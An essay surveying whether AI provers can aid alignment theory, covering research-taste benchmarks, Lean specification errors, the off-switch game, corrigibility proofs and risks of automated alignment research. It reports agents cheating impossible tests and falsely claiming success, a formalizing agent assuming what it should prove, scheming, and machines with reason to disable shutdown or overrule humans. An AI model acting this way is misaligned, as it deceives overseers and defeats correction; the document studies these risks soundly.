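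Kaarel Hänni, another member of Gillen's team, argued in 2026 that AI progress in formal mathematics would matter little for alignment. Hänni thinks that someone who has turned a scientific or philosophical problem into a well-defined mathematical one has usually done most of the work of solving it. Hänni argues that economists and physicists would be excited by the solutions to very few precise mathematical problems, and that for advanced AI there are "basically no" such problems whose solutions would help much. Hänni thinks researchers don't understand how to turn vague problems into mathematical ones systematically, and that there may be no general method. However, Hänni adds that a single pivotal problem would be enough if someone could make it precise and tractable.

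Yudhister Kumar, whose forecast about AI mathematics had prompted the exchange, replied that only some important problems cannot yet be formalized, such as whether different minds would reliably converge on the same moral views. Others are closer to a precise form, such as how to break a neural network into meaningful circuits. Kumar also argued that getting answers quickly and easily helps people who do not yet have the right definition. Physicists could try out more sets of axioms, game theorists could calculate what happens in more kinds of games, and philosophers could quickly see what their principles imply. When another participant said that alignment needs conceptual insight more than additional proofs, Kumar agreed but maintained that people build theories considerably faster when they can easily test the consequences of a definition.

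Hänni and Kumar disagree less than they seem to, because Hänni is talking about the value of solving problems that people have already stated, and Kumar about using proofs to find better ones. The evidence supports Hänni about already stated problems. Even ARC's most precise questions concern random networks, and answering them would still leave the hard parts of its plan undefined. How well Kumar's point holds depends on how developed the definition is. Researchers working on condensation can already change an assumption and ask a machine for the consequences. For counterfactuals, a machine can quickly rule out bad proposals, but people have few good ones to give it.

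## Whether skill at proving carries over to choosing definitions and questions

If AI systems could come up with good definitions, people would not have to propose them all. But developers mostly train provers to solve precisely stated problems, for which a program can reward a correct proof within minutes. The value of a definition becomes clear only later, from what people manage to do with it.

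Logical induction illustrates the difficulty. If a developer in 2015 had trained an AI system to pass the Benford test, Garrabrant's ugly first algorithm would have earned full reward, so training would not have pushed the system to look for the market criterion. The best evidence for that criterion is the other properties that follow from it, and nobody had that evidence until people had worked out the proofs.

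AI systems might still get good at choosing definitions and questions in two ways. Developers might find a substitute reward that a computer can measure now and that predicts later value. Or the skill might come as a by-product of training on proofs.

### Substitute rewards

Rewarding a model for novel proofs does not work well. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that a program can at best reward a proof for differing from the usual methods in the training data, which wrong or needlessly long proofs also do. If developers reward only correctness, the model may learn to write safe, wordy proofs that imitate known ones.

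Another approach is to start from concepts that mathematicians already value. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, a program that forms new concepts by applying simple rules to old ones. One rule turns the relation "$x$ times $z$ equals $y$" into "there is a $z$ such that $x$ times $z$ equals $y$", which means $x$ divides $y$. Counting a number's divisors and then requiring the count to be 2 gives the primes. Other rules produce conjectures, such as that one concept implies another, and an automatic prover tries to settle them.

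Most of the concepts that such rules produce are dull, so the system needs a way to choose which ones to build on. A language model writes short programs that score how interesting a concept is, given everything found so far. Each program then guides an exploration and earns a point whenever the exploration reaches a concept on a fixed list of well-known ones. The language model writes new variants of the highest-scoring programs, and the process repeats. The resulting programs were notably better than hand-written scoring rules at rediscovering elementary number theory and finite fields.

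Because this reward depends on the list, an exploration earns nothing for a concept that mathematicians have not already thought of, however good it is. A program that is good at rediscovering the primes may have learned something general about good concepts, but agent foundations has few accepted concepts to test that on.

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studied theorems instead of definitions, and measured how well a computer can predict which ones mathematicians single out. Mathlib, the Lean library, contains three records of these choices. Contributors list the main results at the top of a file, curators link to some theorems from lists of important ones, and comments in the code refer to some theorems by name, such as "Fermat's little theorem". Gangloff fitted a simple model to features such as the lengths of the statement and proof, and the range of subfields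 the proof draws on. Each method was tested on pairs of theorems from the same subfield, only one of which people had singled out. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the method ranked that theorem higher. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Main results | Lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much later proofs use the theorem | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| Length of the proof relative to the statement | 69% | 67% | 69% |
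| A language model's rating of the statement | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| All features available at the time of the proof | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Those features plus the language model's rating | 81% | 87% | 84% |

Later use does surprisingly badly, and adding it to the other features made no difference, probably because many heavily used results are routine. A fact about rearranging sums may appear in thousands of proofs without anyone finding it interesting. A developer who rewarded a system for producing widely used lemmas might therefore get many routine ones.

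The rest of the table is more encouraging. Mathematicians also largely share the same preferences. A single set of weights for all three records kept 91% to 99% of the predictive power that Gangloff got by fitting each record separately. It looks feasible to train a system to recognize theorems that mathematicians will find interesting.

However, Gangloff's model needs a finished theorem with its proof, and it compares that theorem with others that somebody thought worth adding to a library. It also describes the tastes of pure mathematicians. As Gangloff notes, scientists value mathematics for what it lets them model, compute or predict. Alignment theorists need mathematics for the same purposes. A definition of "agent" that leads to deep and elegant theorems fails them if it does not describe the systems that companies build.

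Developers can also collect expert opinions and train models on them. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 560 short texts that each take a position on a topic such as decision theory or AI risk, with 1,461 arguments against those positions. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, and other researchers independently rated some of them.

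*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, to predict these ratings. Before training, the model gave near-perfect scores to 29% of the worst AI-written arguments and 10% of the worst human-written ones in one test set. After training, it gave such scores to none of them. Training closed about half of the gap between this model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and the improvement persisted when researchers reworded the arguments.

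The next step would be to use the trained judge to reward another model for producing good arguments. The researchers expect this to be difficult, because the second model could probably exploit the judge's weaknesses in many ways without reasoning any better. Provers trained with Lean have far fewer opportunities to do this.

Some people would rather developers did not train models to be better at conceptual reasoning. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that current models are already somewhat misaligned, and that their weakness at conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps them from *scheming*, or working against their developers while hiding it. Supporters of such training accept that it could lead to scheming sooner, but expect the benefit to safety research to outweigh that risk.

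### Arguments about carry-over

If no substitute reward is good enough, alignment researchers would have to hope that models learn to choose definitions while learning to prove theorems. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC says there is a significant possibility that mathematical reasoning transfers to other abilities, and that today's models may already show this. But he expects the effect to be limited, because he thinks that as systems surpass human level, their ability will increasingly depend on finely tuned intuitions about particular specialities. Specialized mathematical ability seems to transfer little in people, and machine learning systems usually transfer skills worse than people do.

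A commenter on Hilton's post strongly suspected that AI companies had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad by making models better at checking proofs in ordinary language, without translating them into Lean. Checking informal arguments is a more general skill than writing Lean. If it generalizes, models should also improve in other areas where the work is informal but fairly easy to check, such as some kinds of software engineering. Hilton agreed that the Olympiad results probably did not come from formalization. But he guessed that training still relied on known answers and reference solutions, which people cannot supply for problems beyond their own ability. He expected slower progress wherever work is harder to check.

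How much this helps with definitions depends on why a particular definition is hard to judge. Sometimes the argument that a definition gives the right result in certain examples has a gap, and a model that is good at checking proofs would probably notice it. Such a model might well have found the flaw in the agent that takes \$5 instead of \$10. But the commenter was talking about areas where people can recognize a good answer fairly easily. With counterfactuals, nobody can say in general what a good answer would be, so it is unclear what the model would check.

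A more optimistic argument is that inventing something new may not be a separate skill. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI in early 2026 that applying a well-known technique and developing a new one lie on a continuum, since a new technique is arguably a hundred things put together. His own ideas usually come after months of thinking about a problem, and he thought that time was one ingredient but did not know whether it was the only one. He then saw the main obstacle for AI as models' inability to do any task that takes a person six months. The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes result make that obstacle look much smaller, so Litt's view now gives more reason to expect models to develop new techniques. However, definitions of "agent" and "goal" cannot be tested the way a mathematician can test a new technique, by whether it proves the theorem.

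Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, objects to treating mathematical research as a single ability. He compares it to programming, where adjusting a user interface and thinking of a truly new algorithm have a lot in common but are very different achievements. Before AI systems had proved any famous conjecture, he argued that thinking of a concept that mathematicians then find interesting is a narrower achievement than proving something nontrivial for the first time, so a system could produce such a proof without being close to producing such a concept. He would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians started taking lots of concepts from models' reasoning and building theories on them. Even then, he adds, a system might be able to find some interesting concepts without having much general ability to invent them.

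### What training on mathematics does to other skills

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on mathematics carries over to other tasks. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by *reinforcement learning*, attempting the problems itself and getting a reward for each correct final answer. Another learned by imitating correct solutions that a larger model had written out in full. Huan and colleagues then evaluated each copy on four mathematics benchmarks, four benchmarks of other reasoning (science questions, programming, planning and medicine), and four benchmarks of tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation.

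| Average score | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Both kinds of training made the model much better at mathematics. But the copy trained by imitation got much worse at tasks that need little reasoning, whereas the one trained by reinforcement improved at everything on average. Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 existing models and found that those trained by reinforcement consistently transferred more of their improvement to other areas. One explanation is that reinforcement learning changes a model less. In answers to mathematics problems, it mainly affected the use of words that connect steps of reasoning,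 such as "But" and "So", while imitation affected many words unrelated to the task.

This is real carry-over, since the model's extra training was only in mathematics. It is harder to say how much the model's reasoning improved. About two-thirds of the gain on other reasoning came from the planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The starting score may have been so low partly because the model did not yet give its answers in the expected form, which many kinds of training would have fixed.

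The experiment also bears only indirectly on the question about definitions. Huan and colleagues rewarded final answers instead of proofs, and their benchmarks have known answers. Their result does not contradict Hilton, who was mostly talking about further training in specialist mathematics for a system that is already an expert. To test his prediction, researchers would have to train a strong prover further and see whether its suggestions for definitions improved.

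### Tests of research judgement

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) also tried to measure judgement directly. *TASTE* tests whether models agree with experienced AI safety researchers about which research proposals are better. Claude Opus 4.6 was given 93 human-written proposals and wrote questions that could have prompted them. Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own, and the model wrote new proposals in response. Researchers then scored each proposal from 1 to 5.

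The researchers' estimated agreement was 53% at first, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Four researchers scored each group of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Agreement then rose to 68% for the judgements they were most confident about. The final test uses only confident judgements where the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

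The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials, so even this result is at the edge of what chance would usually produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

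These scores suggest that skill at proving does not automatically bring good research judgement, because models were already extremely good at mathematics by then. But low scores can have more mundane causes. Fable 5 got 69% on the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions, which means it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how well each one answers it. Better instructions or a little training might fix that. One reader of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had done very little written reasoning and could not search the web.

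*TASTE* also cannot show who is right, because it measures agreement with a group of researchers who could share the same mistakes. All the proposals were for experimental work, so the test gives no direct evidence about whether models can recognize a good definition.

Models do much better at judging arguments. Cooper and colleagues combine three tests into an index on which random guessing scores 0 and the best possible score is probably about 91. In August 2026 Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, and top scores had been rising steadily since late 2024. The main test compares a model's ratings of arguments with those of experts. Another checks that a model's opinions are consistent, for example that it never considers "A and B" more probable than A. The third has 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory, and Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly.

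Training on mathematics may have contributed to the improvement, but models changed in many other ways over those two years. Judging arguments is evidently a different skill from judging proposals, since Opus 5 had the top score on the index but was near chance on *TASTE*. The decision theory result is also less relevant to agent foundations than it looks. The questions behind it have correct answers, whereas the five-and-ten problem is hard because nobody has a satisfactory theory for deriving one.

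In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. It also mentions broader analyses of "experimental research taste" in which AI already exceeds a human expert baseline.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) seems to find the opposite of what Hall and Myers found. Six models read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, which the researchers compared with the papers people published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as people did but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI thought the AI proposals were less likely to succeed. Those whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst.

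These findings are compatible. A model can learn what a field is working on by reading its papers, but Hall and Myers set the higher standard of choosing a better question than a leading researcher would. For agent foundations, the most discouraging result is that the models did worst on ideas that no human paper shared, because a researcher looking for a new definition of "agent" needs an idea that nobody else has had.

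Citations are another possible measure of judgement, and they are easy to collect. *TastyBench* tested whether models could predict how quickly papers would be cited. The models did badly, but the researchers suspect that citation speed is a flawed measure of good taste.

Good judgement matters less when it is easy to try many ideas and use a benchmark to choose between them. In August 2026 Anthropic described AI agents that looked for ways to reduce ten well-understood alignment failures in language models. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. ARC's estimation contest is similar, because a program can score every attempt. Agents would need something more like taste to help ARC define "mechanistic", because a program can't score proposed definitions in the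 same way.

### What alignment theorists report

Alignment theorists have published few detailed accounts of using AI for conceptual work. In March 2026, one agent foundations researcher wrote that a colleague tried to hand a task to a language model at least once a day on average. The models were most useful as a better search engine for relevant known facts. They could quite often write useful code and occasionally combine a few known facts to finish a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything new, they were almost always useless, producing text that sounded relevant but made no sense.

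Abram Demski works on the conditions under which one agent can justifiably trust another, including a later version of itself. In February 2025, he thought models could help with this if they produced fewer fake proofs, but he considered them worse than useless at the time because they produced good-looking answers at the expense of correct ones. The person he was talking to was more pessimistic, and thought models were nowhere near being able to find good formal representations of ideas or invent something like logical induction. Demski replied that the mathematical and conceptual work are both important and overlap, since proving new theorems involves coming up with new concepts.

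Demski's complaint has become much less serious. Models are better at proofs, and a researcher who can write the statement in Lean no longer has to worry about a fake proof. The pessimist's point is harder to answer because the theorems AI systems have proved since 2025 mostly concern concepts people had already defined. The researcher's report from March 2026 also supports the pessimist, but it describes one small team's experience and came months before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. Models that can work on a problem for days might do better at conceptual work too, and researchers in agent foundations would be well placed to find out.

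### Concepts and conjectures from AI systems

The strongest evidence of carry-over would be mathematicians adopting a definition that an AI system introduced. Clear examples are hard to find. Gangloff argues that recent AI contributions, including OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, all pursued a fixed goal with a relatively fixed set of concepts. The Riemann proof is an obvious place to look, since any long proof contains some new definitions, but it is enormous and mathematicians have had it for only two weeks.

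Examples of AI systems making conjectures are easier to find. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes one from physics about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had long assumed that the scattering amplitude for a certain kind of gluon collision was zero at the simplest level of approximation. The amplitude determines how likely the collision is. The human researchers showed that it is not zero in one special case and calculated it by hand for small numbers of gluons, but the formulas became enormous as the number grew. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern, and conjectured a short formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model then found the same formula independently and proved it in about 12 hours.

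The formula was new, and physicists have since used the same approach for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. But the physicists had decided that this special case was worth studying, following a clue in earlier work. The model found a simple pattern in complicated expressions, and a pattern like that can be checked case by case. Alignment researchers could use this kind of help too. For example, they could calculate how well an estimator works on networks with one, two and three layers, then ask a model for the general formula. A model would help less with deciding what "mechanistic" means, because there are no calculated cases to extend.

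The mathematicians behind First Proof set well-specified problems for their test, but they too consider most modern research to be about working out what the question is. In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, went further in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding.

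Settling a famous conjecture used to be a fairly good proxy for gaining understanding, because people often had to develop new ideas to do it and then had to explain those ideas to each other. A machine can produce a proof without an explanation, though mathematicians have since written one for OpenAI's unit distance result. Alignment theorists have even more reason than pure mathematicians to want understanding, since they hope to apply what they learn from a theorem to systems that do not exactly match its assumptions.

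AI systems can produce questions about alignment, such as the open problems in Levine's collection. Gangloff makes the general point that when ideas become easy to generate, choosing between them becomes the bottleneck. The number of problems in Levine's collection will be weaker evidence of the models' taste than which ones mathematicians choose to work on and whether any of the answers matter to alignment researchers.

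## Whether a checked theorem says what was meant

Before a prover can work on an alignment problem, someone has to state it in Lean, and Lean does not check whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Mathematicians who use provers have often run into this specification gap.

### Statements that came out wrong

*Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of problem statements in Lean, records a contributor's mistake in defining polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as $3x^2 + x + 5$. The definition required the coefficient of $x^i$ to be odd for every whole number $i$. But in Lean a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of $x$, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any theorem beginning "every polynomial with odd coefficients" was true for lack of counterexamples, and so was the same theorem with the opposite conclusion.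 A prover could have proved both in a few lines.

Contributors have fixed 291 mistranslations in the collection. In nearly half of them, the translator had misstated something, for instance by dropping an assumption. About a third came from Lean's conventions, such as the rule that subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. People who know both Lean and the subject review every contribution, but an audit of 100 statements still found 14 that did not match their source. Seven were small changes that left the problem at least as hard, four could not be proved as written, and three weakened the intended claim.

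Other mismatches arise in the informal problem, before anyone formalizes it in Lean. One problem on a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green is whether two families of functions are the same. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that DeepMind's agent Nexus solved it for real-valued functions, and that Green then explained he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search later suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and Nexus proved that it works. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, points out in the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that Erdős published two versions of problem 124. An AI system solved the easier one, which Erdős may have written down wrongly.

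Provers can also exploit a statement that doesn't restrict what they fill in. Some problems ask for an unknown value, which the prover has to supply as part of the statement. *h1* warns that this can make the theorem empty. For example, a prover asked for the smallest number with some property could define its answer as "the smallest number with that property" and then prove that the answer is correct.

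One defence is to test definitions as programmers test code. *Formal Conjectures* contains more than 2,000 small test statements, and its maintainers regularly run AlphaProof on the whole collection. When AlphaProof proves or refutes something surprisingly easily, the usual reason is a mistranslation. Alignment researchers could also test their definitions. In the earlier example of an AI system that may delete files only with permission, a test that the system cannot authorize itself would have exposed the bad definition at once, but only if someone had thought of that test.

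### How accurate automatic translation is

Machine translation into Lean was poor until recently. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which 60.7% of the statements that Lean accepted as well formed failed a check of their meaning.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested translation into Lean on 227 statements from university textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two language models both judged that it matched the original. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced 198 translations that compiled (87.2%), but only 131 passed as faithful (57.7%). Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 rejected translations were wrong. The agent had repaired its drafts using Lean's error messages, which do not flag changes in meaning. These repairs made many more drafts compile, but nearly half of the additional translations did not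 pass as faithful.

Newer models do much better, and translating a textbook theorem is close to a solved problem. One of the two judges accepted 83% of the translations that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote without tools, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 under the same conditions. A closer review of the 54 translations that the judge rejected found only four real errors. The accepted translations probably contain a few more, since people who checked accepted translations by older systems disagreed with about 4% of them.

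Research papers are harder to translate because a mistake in one definition affects everything that depends on it. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Lean*, had AI agents translate 20 papers on mathematical optimization into Lean, including the proofs. Every project compiled with no gaps. Experts then compared 494 definitions, theorems and other items with the papers and judged 473 (95.7%) faithful. The other 21 had passed every automatic check.

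Thirteen of the 20 papers had no such errors, whereas only about a third would have escaped them if the errors were spread evenly. In the worst paper, six of 24 items were wrong. Some errors can arise late, because an agent that repeatedly failed to prove a theorem was allowed to add a missing assumption. This is often legitimate, since a paper may state an assumption once and rely on it throughout. But Bai and colleagues give an example in which the agent assumed key facts that the proof was supposed to establish. Such an error is especially dangerous in a safety argument because it appears where the argument is weakest.

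Translating by hand is not obviously safer than translating with AI. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) asked seven people who knew some Lean to formalize short proofs. Access to 2025 AI tools raised their chance of getting both the statement and the proof right by about 30 percentage points.

Someone therefore has to read the final statement. In his forecast *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), the number theorist Kontorovich says he would not rely on an AI system that wrote 100 papers a day with one of them wrong, because he would have to check them all. He would happily use one that wrote ten a year with Lean proofs, provided he had learned to read formal statements well enough to be sure they matched what he wanted. Checking the statement was easy for the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released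 in November 2026, because the hypothesis is short and experts had vetted its Lean statement in advance. There is no vetted statement for a theorem about a safe AI system. A reader would have to check all of its definitions, which must describe the system, the people overseeing it and their surroundings.

### Alignment theory's missing library

In the winter of 2024–25, an undergraduate predicted in the online post *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* that AI models would soon write excellent Lean proofs, and said alignment theorists had two or three months to prepare. The post urged them to agree on Lean definitions for the objects they study, and urged each researcher to have a list of 100 to 1,000 questions ready to ask. It also insisted on formal proofs, because models at the time tended to hide the flaws in their informal ones.

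The list of questions never appeared because nobody had formalized most of the objects needed to state them, including probabilistic networks, computational complexity and Nash equilibria (sets of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone). The student discovered this after a few weeks of learning Lean. A project to define the missing objects soon became too large for one person, and the winter break ended.

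Mathlib had similar gaps in pure mathematics. In September 2025 Kontorovich could not state most of the theorems that interested him. In November the mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted in the Zulip discussion that Mathlib contained elliptic curves but neither of the two quantities that are equal under the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem.

Some of the gaps have since narrowed. *Formal Conjectures* contains 251 files of definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks, including Turing machines, which are the basis of complexity theory. But the collection is mostly number theory and combinatorics, and neither probability nor game theory is among its ten largest subjects.

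More importantly, a missing library is less of an obstacle now. Mathlib also lacked much of the background for the optimization papers that Bai and colleagues translated, so they first had AI agents formalize part of a textbook and then built on that. A few researchers could probably now do the same for game theory. The student's other recommendation has held up less well, because textbooks have settled definitions of a Nash equilibrium to translate, but none of "agent" or of the consequences of an action not taken.

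### The off-switch game

Even a faithful translation of a true theorem can mislead people about safety if they forget what it assumes. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley described the *off-switch game*, a model of why a machine might let people switch it off. The machine aims to benefit a human but is unsure whether a particular action would do so. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. If the human always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the action could turn out to be either good or bad.

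Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and let $e$ be the probability that the human makes the wrong decision:

| Machine's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect human | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs | $10(1-e)$ | $-10e$ | $6 - 10e$ |

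With a perfect human, the machine gains 4 by deferring instead of acting. That advantage shrinks as the human makes more mistakes. Deferring is worth $6 - 10e$, which exceeds the 2 from acting only when $e$ is below 0.4, so a machine that expects a higher error rate will act without asking.

The threshold also depends on how confident the machine is. If it thinks the action is good with probability $p$, acting is worth $20p - 10$ and deferring is worth $10p - 10e$. Deferring therefore beats acting only when

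$$e < 1 - p.$$

A machine that is 95% sure defers only to a human who errs less than 5% of the time, and one that is 99% sure defers only to a human who errs less than 1% of the time. If the machine's confidence is misplaced, it will overrule the human in cases where the human should have stopped it.

Lean would accept a proof of the original theorem, which assumes a perfectly rational human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stated that assumption openly and also studied fallible humans. The danger is that people will shorten the theorem to "uncertain machines let us switch them off", which omits the assumption.

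In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth gives two reasons to doubt that conclusion. The first is that a machine might not value learning. An agent that maximizes expected value and updates its beliefs in the standard way never expects free information to make it worse off, but agents that follow other decision rules sometimes prefer not to know. In the game above, this matters only if the human can err, because deferring to a perfect human is at least as good as the alternatives whether the action is good or bad. The second reason is that even a machine that values learning may not be certain that it will learn what people actually want. People give hasty or badly informed instructions, and a machine that knows this has some reason to discount them.

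People would have to measure how often a real overseer errs and how often a real AI system will think the overseer has erred, because no prover can determine either.

### Corrigibility

The off-switch game makes obedience depend on the machine's opinion of human judgement. *Corrigibility* is meant to be sturdier. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term in a 2015 paper for AI systems that cooperate when their makers try to correct them, even though most goals give a system reason to resist. They listed four requirements. A corrigible system should:

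- tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or shut it down;
- not deceive or manipulate them;
- repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Soares and colleagues then looked at a narrower problem, a machine with a shutdown button, and could not solve even that. Suppose a machine expects 100 points from finishing its task and 0 if somebody presses the button, so it has a reason to disable the button. Its designers could remove that reason by awarding it 100 points for being shut down, but the machine would then gain nothing from keeping the button working, and might build an assistant that has no button.

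In work for the January 2026 AAAI conference, Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, published what he describes as the first rigorous guarantees of corrigibility. His machine has five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward it for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no lower score can compensate for a loss on a higher one. For example, if the task is worth at most 1 point and the smallest lie loses 0.1 points before weighting, then with any weight above 10 on truthfulness, lying for the sake of the task lowers the total score.

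Nayebi proves that the best strategy for such a machine is corrigible in his sense, both for a single decision and over many. Unlike the off-switch game result, this holds however irrational the human is, because the machine gets points for deferring whether or not the human is right. If the machine learns its scores imperfectly or plans badly, the bound on its chance of failure worsens only linearly.

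One reader of Nayebi's summary doubted that strict priorities can work under uncertainty. If writing a report were a billionth of a percent more likely to damage the off switch than doing nothing, a machine that put the switch absolutely first would never write the report. Nayebi answered that the safety scores test only the immediate step and require no long-range prediction. The reader accepted that this works mathematically, but thought the hard part would be building a real AI system that is short-sighted in this way.

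The proof cannot establish that the five scores amount to corrigibility, because that depends on how corrigibility is defined. The scores clearly cover much of the 2015 list, including shutdown and the systems that a machine builds. They penalize lies, as well as misleading truths that affect access to the off switch. But a machine could leave the switch alone, say nothing false, and choose which facts to mention so that the human approves a bad plan. Soares and colleagues would count that as manipulation, and it is not clear that any of the scores would prevent it. The scores also don't directly reward repairing a broken safety measure other than the switch.

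Another reader asked whether "don't kill all the humans" should be part of the core, since dead people cannot correct anything. Nayebi replied that it fits under the fourth score, because killing everyone would destroy so many future options. That answer is reasonable, but it depends on which future options the designers tell the machine to preserve. People noticed this case because it is extreme. A less obvious flaw in a definition could go unnoticed for much longer, even if the proof that uses the definition is valid.

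Nayebi also shows, with the kind of argument Turing used for the halting problem, that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will stay safe forever. Checking behaviour over a limited period is feasible, so he recommends repeated short audits.

### How honest research agents could mislead people

Some AI companies hope to have AI agents do most alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could lead people to release a dangerous system even if the agents are not scheming. The research is supposed to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation of AI is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues think this assessment could look convincing but be badly wrong.

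Their argument starts from the difference between crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, which have clear standards of success, and fuzzy tasks, which do not. Human judgement goes wrong in systematic ways on some fuzzy tasks, and a safety assessment involves at least two of these. First, researchers have to judge how much indirect measurements reveal about whether an AI system would seize power, because they cannot safely test this by giving it the chance. Second, they have to combine many such results.

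The second task is easy to underestimate. Suppose we start out thinking it 50% likely that a model is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the probability is about 5%. That is 50 times higher, even though none of the papers contains a mistake. Checking one paper's theorem in Lean would not make that paper informative if the theory were wrong.

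Human researchers also make both kinds of error, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors to be harder to catch. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model share blind spots, produce more work than people can read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that no human can follow. Later work exposes such errors in most sciences, but in alignment research the first sign of a mistake could be the release of a misaligned system.

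There is some evidence that agents misreport their work. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. But people can still catch most such errors fairly easily, so these figures do not measure the hidden errors the argument is about. Bowkis and colleagues establish that the failure is possible and give good reasons to expect it, but nobody knows how common it would be. They suggest finding out by giving agents the records of finished research projects whose results they have not seen, and comparing the agents' judgement with the original researchers'.

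Provers remove one source of error, since nobody has to trust an agent's proofs, but they may make another worse. A reviewer who sees that Lean has checked the hardest part of an argument may look less carefully at the definitions and at the explanation of why the theorem applies.

### Which research people can evaluate

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares fields by how people judge work in them. In some fields, researchers try to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, they get plenty of feedback from experiments and mathematics but have no single number to improve. In *conceptual research*, which includes philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, people can judge a claim only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith thinks humans have done well in normal science and fairly poorly in conceptual research, where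 disagreements can last for centuries.

He classes most experimental alignment research as normal science and is reasonably optimistic about automating it, partly because companies will want AI systems that can do biology and physics and will have to solve similar evaluation problems. His examples of conceptual research include making alignment concepts more precise and understanding the nature of agency, which make up most of agent foundations. By his account, people would find automated work in agent foundations harder to check than other kinds of alignment research.

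Carlsmith classifies research by how people can check it, not by the kind of thinking it takes. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense because physicists could test its predictions. Formalizing a question can make part of it easier to check. After Garrabrant and colleagues defined a logical inductor, anyone could check what followed from the definition. People still had to argue about whether the definition described good reasoning, although each theorem gave them another fact to use in that argument.

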